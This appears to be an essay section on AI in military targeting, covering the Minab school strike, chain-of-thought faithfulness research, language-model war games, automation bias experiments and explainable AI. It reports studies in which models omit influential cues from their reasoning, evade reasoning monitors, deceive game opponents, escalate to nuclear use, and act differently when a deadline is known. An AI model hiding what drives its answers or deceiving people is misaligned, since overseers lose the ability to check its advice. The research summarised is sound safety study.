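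A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion the same month. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile or by damage from the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission found that American forces aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, not that they knew it was full of children. This is consistent with the database error, since planners might deliberately hit a building listed as part of a base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

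### What part AI played at Minab

The sources give two accounts of AI's part in the strike. According to Gizmodo, unnamed officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. By that account, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. Semafor's sources also blamed people. In September, Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

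Both can be true. The wrong label was in the database long before the war, so the error need not have come from an AI model. Staff may then have skipped checks because they believed the software was making them. Palantir replied, according to Hindustan Times, that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. But a source cited in the same report said that after the strike the company built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If so, the staff had expected a check that Maven did not yet provide.

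The staff did not know whether Maven compared a target's label with recent imagery, but an engineer who had built it could have told them. Their ignorance did not come from unreadable weights. It was more like that of the Patriot crew, who did not know how broad the computer's criteria were.

Semafor also said AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because people had missed public information about the school and small changes in satellite images. Whether AI would have avoided the mistake depends on the data it received. An image model comparing old and new pictures of the site might have noticed the playground, and a language model with web access might have found the school's website. A language model given only the database entry would have repeated that the site was an IRGC facility, probably in confident language.

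No official has said publicly whether Maven nominated or ranked the school, whether Claude processed any document about it, or what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen. Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. The claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day does not show whether the school was among them, because nobody has published the list. An AI system might have proposed the school, passed along a human proposal, or never handled the target. The only specific claim about AI in the reported findings is that people expected too much of Maven.

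Lawfare argues from this that the Pentagon, not its software, is to blame, because the Pentagon had dropped practices meant to prevent this kind of mistake. That argument is persuasive about responsibility, but the role of AI is still relevant because the next inquiry may concern a target that a model did propose.

### Whether written reasons show how a model decided

After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that armies learn from their failures this way, and that they could not do so if a system nominated targets "by a route no one can follow". Language models seem to offer a remedy, because many current models write out their working at length, in a text called a chain of thought, before they answer.

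The text a language model writes while working toward an answer affects that answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. But the network also does a great deal of calculation that never appears in the text. The text can therefore omit something that changed the answer, or give a plausible argument for a conclusion the network would have reached without it.

Researchers test for this by planting a cue. In a military version, a tester would give a model reports on two buildings and ask which is more likely to be a command post. Suppose it picks the first. The tester then repeats the question with one added line, "The colonel believes it is the second building." If the model now picks the second, the added line is almost certainly the cause, provided the tester has ruled out random variation between runs. The tester then checks whether the reasons mention the colonel:

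share of honest explanations = switched answers that mention the cue / all switched answers

If the colonel's opinion changes the answer in 100 cases and the model mentions it in 25, the share is 25%. In the other 75, an officer would read an argument about antennas and guards without learning that the colonel's guess had changed the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its explanation 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that admitted it, so a long, careful-looking explanation can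 still omit what changed the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting cues. They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. They judged this to happen in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it used a chain of thought. The same Claude model looks poor on the planted-cue test and nearly perfect on this one because the tests measure different things. A model can answer consistently and still fail to mention a cue that influenced it.

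Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a planted cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from about 40% to 90%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in roughly 88% of the working texts but only 29% of the final answers. A busy officer in a headquarters is likely to read only the final answer, and so could miss the acknowledgment.

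These tests may exaggerate the problem. A model doesn't need to reason to use a hint that gives away the answer to a multiple-choice question, so it has little need to write about the hint. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the working text is much more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. Comparing dozens of conflicting reports about a building could be such a task. But this argument weakens as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

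A model can accurately explain its recommendation and still be relying on false information. If a model had recommended the Minab school as a target because a database listed it as an IRGC facility, it could have given exactly that reason and passed every planted-cue test. These tests measure whether an explanation matches the information that influenced the model's recommendation, but an officer also needs to know whether that information is true. The explanation would still have been useful, because the officer could have used it to identify which record to check.

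### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders might also ask a language model what to do in a crisis, which involves more judgment than sorting reports. To study the advice a model might give, researchers have had models play national leaders in war games.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had the same language model control eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models and three opening scenarios: a quiet one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action for escalation, with values such as 4 points for posturing, 28 for a violent attack and 60 for a nuclear one.

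All five models escalated at times, often suddenly and even when the scenario began quietly, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. Most came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output for one attack included the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." No army would buy that version as an adviser, and the other models are long out of date, so the study matters today mainly for its method, which later researchers adapted.

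A second line of work tests whether a model gives the same advice twice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five models on open-ended requests for advice in a crisis between the United States and China. It scored how much the answers differed in meaning, giving little weight to changes in wording alone. All five models gave answers that differed in substance. The study then set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, and reworded the request without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this rewording changed the advice more than random sampling had. A staff officer who types "options to respond" instead of "possible responses" might therefore get a different recommendation and have no reason to suspect it.

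Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one.

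At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. The ladder included eight concessions, from a minor one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down.

One model, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a fixed end. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won 75% of the time. Tests using only open-ended games would have made it look cautious.

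The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which Payne takes as evidence that they deliberately deceived opponents and modeled how those opponents thought. The moves support part of this, because a model that repeatedly announces one thing and does another is deceptive in effect. The planted-cue tests are a reason to be more cautious about the motives the models gave. A model that wrote that it escalated to restore its credibility may have escalated for that reason, or because its training text includes many strategists who write that way.

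*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models simulating the same teams in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their advice shifted with changes in the scenario. The simulated players also agreed with one another too readily, and giving them extreme views, such as strict pacifism, had little effect on their choices. A simulated staff meeting is therefore a poor substitute for a real one, where a lawyer or a skeptical colonel may keep objecting.

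All these experiments leave out much of what happens in a headquarters. A model in a game chooses the action, while a model in Maven would write a paragraph that several people might read, change or ignore. The games reward winning, losing a city has no real consequences, and the model may well respond as it would to fiction. The 95% figure therefore does not estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, let alone how often a president would agree.

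The simulations are more useful for finding out what changes a model's advice. If a deadline or a reworded question alters the recommendation in a simulation, testers have good reason to try the same changes on the model a headquarters uses, with its own instructions and documents. To learn about staff work, they would also need to test the staff. They could give two groups of officers the same file on a site with an out-of-date label, let only one group consult a model, and count how many in each group find the mistake.

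## How far operators rely on advice they cannot check

Whether an officer catches an out-of-date label depends on what else is on the screen, how long they have to look, and whether they are willing to overrule the software. Psychologists have studied that willingness since the 1990s, mostly in students, and a few teams have recently tested cadets and soldiers. People followed wrong advice more often than not in some of these experiments but seemed reluctant to follow any advice in others.

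### What a reviewer can check

Judging by public demonstrations of systems like Maven, a reviewer typically has an image with a box around an object, a label, perhaps a confidence score, a position on a map and a button to approve. The reviewer can agree with the software on that basis alone, but needs evidence that the model did not supply in order to disagree, such as an older image of the same place, the date of each source, or a report from someone who has seen the site. A record of how often the model has been wrong about similar objects in similar terrain would also help.

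Even a reviewer with good evidence may have reasons not to act on it. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* points out that a commander who wrongly trusts intuition may look negligent, while one who followed an AI recommendation can claim to have used the most advanced tool available.

A reviewer also cannot reject a choice the software made by leaving an option out. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. Here the other options "never appear at all", as with the launcher in the wood that scored just below the threshold.

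Time limits how much analysts can check. Suppose 20 analysts each spend a 12-hour shift only reviewing nominations, for a total of 14,400 minutes a day. With 1,000 nominations a day, they have about 14 minutes for each, which may be enough to find an older image and ask a colleague about it, but with 10,000 they have about 86 seconds.

The analysts could spend ten minutes on each of the most doubtful tenth, but that would leave 29 seconds for each of the others. They would also have to pick out the doubtful ones before examining them, probably by confidence score, so mistakes with the highest confidence scores would get only 29 seconds each. One Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect.

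### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong prompt (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no prompt (an error of omission). In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz illustrates the underlying misjudgment with an algorithm that is right 80% of the time but that people treat as if it were right 95% of the time.

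The opposite error is the trust gap, a reluctance to use a machine that performs better than people believe. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion when it occurs in an individual. Kahn and her co-authors count the USS Vincennes as an example because, by their account, the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner.

A little arithmetic shows how both errors arise. Suppose an analyst and a machine each judge whether an object is a tank, and they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. If the machine is right with frequency a, the analyst is right with frequency h, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the machine is the one that is right is:

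P = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Suppose an analyst is right 90% of the time and a machine is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the machine is right in only 31% of cases, so the analyst should not switch to the machine's answer. But if the analyst believes the machine is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 68% and switching seems sensible, which is automation bias. If the machine really is right 95% of the time but the analyst believes the figure is 80%, there is a trust gap, and the analyst will overrule the machine and be wrong in 68% of their disagreements.

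P is above one half whenever a is greater than h. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the analyst should therefore defer to the machine only if it is more accurate than they are on this kind of case. Opacity makes that hard to know. Suppose a recognizer is right 95% of the time over desert and 65% over forest, for an average of 80%, and analysts know only the average. An analyst who is right 85% of the time everywhere would always overrule the machine, even over desert, where it is more accurate. An analyst who is right 75% of the time everywhere would always defer to it, even over forest, where it is less accurate. If they knew which features of the image the recognizer relied on, they might be able to tell when to trust it.

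More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. Horowitz notes that people soon stop relying on an algorithm that is no better than a coin flip, but find it hard to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### Wrong prompts in a flight simulator

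The classic experiment is a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

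In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka writes that each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

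Yet the students with the aid did better overall.

| Events handled correctly, on average | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 ordinary mistakes and caused about six new ones. If a new mistake is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one, the aid does more harm than good. In targeting, following a wrong prompt may mean bombing the wrong building, which can be far worse than missing a launcher.

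The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's directions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Many still followed its wrong prompts, so their problem was more that they did not look at the gauges than that they misjudged its accuracy. Telling analysts a model's true error rate would not necessarily make them check its output.

Skitka then tested three precautions on 144 other students. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt made a measurable difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions. Requiring two analysts to approve each target may therefore add less protection than it seems to, especially if each expects the other to check.

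Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related trial in which pilots flying a simulated airliner received a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

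### Friend or enemy

Military versions of these experiments usually ask people to identify something, give them advice and let them change their answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

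People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for those with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

These figures count changed answers, not mistakes, so the fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgment or more stubbornness. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. But among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which does suggest better judgment.

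People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which it had carried. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

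| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Right before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot happened to agree, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its opinion contained no information. Its humanlike appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their identifications 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when a machine disagreed through a plain text box.

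The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so they had good reason to switch to its answer. Their belief that the robot was better was false, but they could not find this out because the researchers never disclosed the right answers and participants could not look at the marked image again. Holbrook and his co-authors stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The experiment is better evidence of what people do when they cannot check advice than of how often an analyst with a photograph would defer to the advice.

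### Cadets, soldiers and officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the AI was right or wrong, and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

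Military training may explain part of the difference, but other factors may too. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, although the estimates of 8% and 18% adjust for this. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were volunteers. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, whether the adviser was human or AI, which suggests good judgment.

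Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, which probably overstates their distrust. In the study, people count as following advice only if they switch answers. The 516 cadet trials make up almost all of the easier rounds that had AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice.

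*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is the study closest to real targeting. It tested a detailed replica of a military targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a first-hand account of what appears to be the same study. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, and more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias but cautioned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

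This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply do what a targeting machine recommends. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, so soldiers who trust both too readily would show no special bias toward the software. Also, refusing a strike is an error only if the target was genuine and the expected harm was acceptable. Lavender's users described months of pressure to find more targets, which an experiment can hardly reproduce.

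A smaller American study suggests that people can be swayed by advice whether it comes from a machine or a human. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command center. The cadets then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and ten of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended the reverse, 28 of those 30 changed again.

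Studies of senior officers have mostly used questionnaires instead of observing them use a system. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They expressed more trust in AI that was precise, served nonlethal purposes, stayed under some human control and had international oversight. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major rival. Such answers are weak evidence of what officers would do when using a system, since the airline pilots also gave cautious answers on paper after shutting down a working engine.

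Civilian results therefore apply only partly to soldiers. Pilots and students both obeyed false prompts, so professional experience does not always prevent automation bias, but the West Point and Israeli results make it unsafe to apply Holbrook's 58% or 67% to soldiers. The task may matter as much as the person. Skitka's students had to keep tracking a target while they checked the gauges, whereas the cadets had no second task and committed to an answer before receiving advice. A Maven user often starts from an object that the software has already marked, which is closer to Skitka's design.

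### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that these opposite errors tend to dominate at different times. His model compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it is. At first, people overestimate the technology and rely on it too much. Disappointment or accidents then lower their expectations while the technology keeps improving, which creates a trust gap. Finally, knowledge and experience bring expectations into line with performance, which he calls calibration.

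His historical example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles, although the newer weapons were already mature. The generals' caution probably hurt the army's performance. A more recent survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when both had identical capabilities.

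Horowitz writes about nuclear stability, where he considers the first stage the most dangerous because a military might trust an early-warning algorithm too much. He adds that a small trust gap could be useful there, since some doubt about a good algorithm guards against automation bias. He calls the model "notional" and accepts that individuals vary, some technologies skip the early hype, and accidents can set adoption back.

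Horowitz's model helps explain why evidence of overtrust and evidence of distrust can both be right, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular army will do, since one army can make both errors at once. The Central Command staff who reportedly relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence could still have distrusted its detections in bad weather. The survey of 9,000 people does not confirm the model's sequence either. People who knew least about AI were relatively wary of it, and reliance peaked among those who knew somewhat more. This does not contradict Horowitz, because his stages describe whole communities over time, but the survey supports his claim about knowledge better than his claim about order.

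Frequent updates also make it harder for analysts to learn when to trust a model, since a new version may have different weaknesses from the one they know.

### Learning when mistakes stay hidden

Experience teaches people how far to trust a model only if they find out when they were wrong. Suppose analysts approve 1,000 of a model's nominations, 100 of them are mistakes, and investigators discover five. An analyst who counts only the known mistakes would conclude that the model is right 99.5% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Mistaken refusals are even harder to discover. If an analyst rejects a genuine launcher, it may drive away without anyone learning of the mistake. Hidden mistakes can thus make a trusting analyst more trusting and leave a skeptical one with little evidence that the skepticism is unjustified.

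People who practice with a flawed aid can also learn to make its errors. In three experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested people who classified images with help from a biased AI. In the third, participants kept making the AI's kind of error after the researchers removed the AI, and the error did not fade over later trials. An analyst who has spent a year confirming a recognizer's labels may check it less independently than a newcomer would.

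Horowitz puts most weight on training, education and a generation of officers who grew up with algorithms. Skitka's results give training some support, but even the students who had learned about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong prompts. An analyst also cannot learn from general familiarity with AI that a particular model confuses a certain water tanker with a launcher.

A headquarters could supply the missing feedback itself by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and telling analysts afterward how they did. It could also have a separate team recheck a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, with more time and other sources. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of it. At an hour per case, the recheck would take 200 hours, less than one day's work for the 20 analysts in the earlier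 example.

The rechecking team would have to take new samples for new models and new terrain, and would need evidence from outside the system under review. A team that used the same database as the original analysts would have wrongly confirmed that the Minab school was a military facility.

### When the machine is the better judge

It would be unfair to compare a fallible machine with an ideal analyst. Horowitz observes that tired, angry and poorly trained people make mistakes that kill people, and that algorithms could do some tasks better. In the podcast interview he proposes asking instead, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" An analyst in the eleventh hour of a shift may miss a playground that image-comparison software would flag, and a frightened crew may mistake an airliner for an attacker. Skitka's own experiment supports Horowitz, since students did better overall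 with an imperfect aid than without one.

The argument is strongest where tests have compared people, the machine, and people using the machine on the same task under realistic conditions. All three are needed because even a good machine can make a team worse if people follow its mistakes in cases they would have got right on their own. The version of Maven covered by Pentagon figures published in 2024 failed the simplest of these comparisons, because it did worse than human analysts.

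A lower error rate can still lead to more wrong strikes if the staff attacks more targets. If a staff working without software attacks 100 targets and is wrong about 20% of them, it makes 20 mistakes. If a software aid cuts the error rate to 10% but lets the staff attack 1,000 targets, the staff makes 100 mistakes. A commander could argue that the additional strikes may shorten the war and save lives overall, but an accuracy test cannot show whether they do.

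## Explanation and testing as remedies

Software that explains each answer could help analysts decide when to defer to a model. Another proposed remedy is to test the system so many times that its record can replace an explanation.

### Four kinds of explanation

Some models, like the ranking formula with its visible weight on civilian harm, need no separate explanation because people can follow them directly. In *Managing Expectations*, a policy brief on explainable AI in the military, Mohan (2022) reports that such models have proved too limited for many real tasks. For a deep network, other software has to work out an explanation afterward.

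One way to compute a heat map of what affected the score gives each input i the value:

h_i = x_i × g_i

Here x_i is the input's value and g_i is the slope, or how fast z rises as that input rises. In the two-weight launcher recognizer, where z = 2.0 × s + 3.0 × r − 2.5, the slopes are the weights. For the truck on a desert road, which the model wrongly reported as a launcher, shape contributes 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 and the road contributes 1 × 3.0 = 3.0. The map would be bright over the road and faint over the truck, so an operator could rightly suspect a false alarm. In a real network the inputs are pixels. The software finds all their slopes in one backward pass through the network, much as training does for the weights, then smooths and colors the result.

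The same formula can also hide pixels that influenced the network's decision. A black pixel has a value of 0, so it gets no color however strongly the network responds to it, and the map could make a dark launcher look irrelevant even though the network detected it. Software also often scales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest color, which makes weak evidence look as vivid as strong evidence. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. For one photograph, a network's heat map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked almost the same as its map of the evidence for a flute.

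The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that medical heat maps sometimes highlight surgical staples or pen marks that accompanied a disease in the training images. If a map highlights a staple, a doctor may recognize that the network is relying on a shortcut. A map that highlights a tumor can be more dangerous if the network was responding to something else, because the map matches what the doctor expected to see.

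Another method shows the operator the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one. These can reveal a wrong label. But the software can always find a nearest image, even for an object unlike anything in the training data. The network may also match two images because the ground looks similar, while an operator who sees a row of launchers assumes that it matched the vehicles.

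Software can also work out what would have changed the model's answer. The reporting threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a z of about 0.41, and the truck on the desert road has a z of 0.9. Making the truck look nothing like a launcher would lower z only to 0.5, so the software would still report it. Hiding 17% of the road would lower z below the threshold, and the truck would not be reported. An operator who learned this would know that the model had mostly responded to the road.

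With a real photograph, however, the smallest change that alters the system's answer is often a faint speckle across many pixels, which means nothing to an operator. Designers therefore restrict the explanation to changes that people can name, such as removing the gun or the road. The explanation cannot include the road if nobody listed it as a possible change.

One way to explain a model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. The software makes many altered copies of an image, records the original model's score for each and fits a short formula or a few rules to the results. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call this model induction. The substitute is easy to read, but it can behave differently from the original. If the original is wrong about 50 of 1,000 images, a substitute that agrees with it on 95% of them could disagree on exactly those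 50, and its rules would look sensible because they left out the original's mistakes.

Each of these methods explains one model. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB point out that users also need to understand how a system's trained networks and written rules work together, which is much harder to explain. For example, a heat map over a launcher would not show why the system ranked that launcher fourth.

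### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA, the agency behind the dogfighting trials, began a four-year program on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha describe its intended user as someone like an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which of the software's recommendations to report or pursue. The program was meant to help such people understand, manage and appropriately trust AI systems without giving up much accuracy. Gunning and Aha saw a tension between accuracy and explainability, which they illustrated with a graph of "notional" values, not measurements.

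Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The researchers planned to compare four groups: people who received full explanations, partial explanations or no explanations, and people who used an ordinary system that could not generate them. They would measure how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system's behavior, how well they did their task and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

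Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, summarizes user studies with about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of whom took part without supervision, for example through an online crowdwork site. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. The slides do not give the size of these effects, so it is unclear how often the benefit outweighed the effort.

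In one study, software explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar images with and without the condition. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. An explanation can therefore help users predict a system's output without helping them judge the case itself. An analyst who knew exactly which objects a target-recognition system would label as launchers would still have to find out whether those objects were launchers.

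Some of the program's successes were tools for developers. One raised a network's accuracy at distinguishing types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9% by comparing the evidence behind an answer with the evidence the network had used in training. Another helped people find models poisoned with a hidden trigger, and as of September 2020, people using it did better than automated detectors alone. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the planned final product was a library of software for building future explainable systems.

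### Better decisions or more trust

Explanations can help people accept good advice, resist bad advice, or do one at the expense of the other. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who use software to detect intrusions into drone systems, compares each person's decisions before and after using an explanation interface. It uses two measures, relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

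RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose that in 1,000 cases, there are 100 in which the analyst is initially wrong and the AI is right, and 50 in which the analyst is initially right and the AI is wrong. Explanations raise the share of the first group in which the analyst switches to the AI's answer (RAIR) from 50% to 70%, but lower the share of the second group in which the analyst keeps the original answer (RSR) from 80% to 60%. The analyst then corrects 20 more mistakes and makes ten new ones. Overall accuracy rises by one percentage point, but this may not be an improvement if the ten new mistakes are approvals of wrong targets.

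In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanation interfaces improved people's understanding and increased their trust, but also made them rely on the AI too much. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. These findings about trust are correlations, so they do not prove that trust caused the extra mistakes.

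*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, also found that explanations raised trust. Participants' average trust ratings were 8.4 for their own scoring, 7.3 for an AI without explanations and 8.8 for one with explanations. These ratings cannot establish whether participants trusted the AI too much, though the researchers saw strong signs of misplaced trust, because trusting software more than oneself is a mistake only if the software is less accurate. One participant described looking at why the AI had marked something and then deciding "who was right", which is how explanations are supposed to work.

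Explanations have done less well in tests of doctors' accuracy than in questionnaires, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's answer, and 88.5% when a heat map explaining the answer was added. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were wrong. If every change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the heat maps altered only about 2% of the diagnoses.

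The neurosurgeon study used a staged design to separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Researchers who show people both at once may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used a staged design, and concluded that the value of AI support depends on the task.

The form of an explanation also affects how readily people accept an AI's mistakes. Earlier research cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than mistaken text, and the two together could mislead people even more. When pictures and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025)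 reports that explanations using rules or similar examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even wrong ones. It also notes that user studies of explanations often reach inconsistent results.

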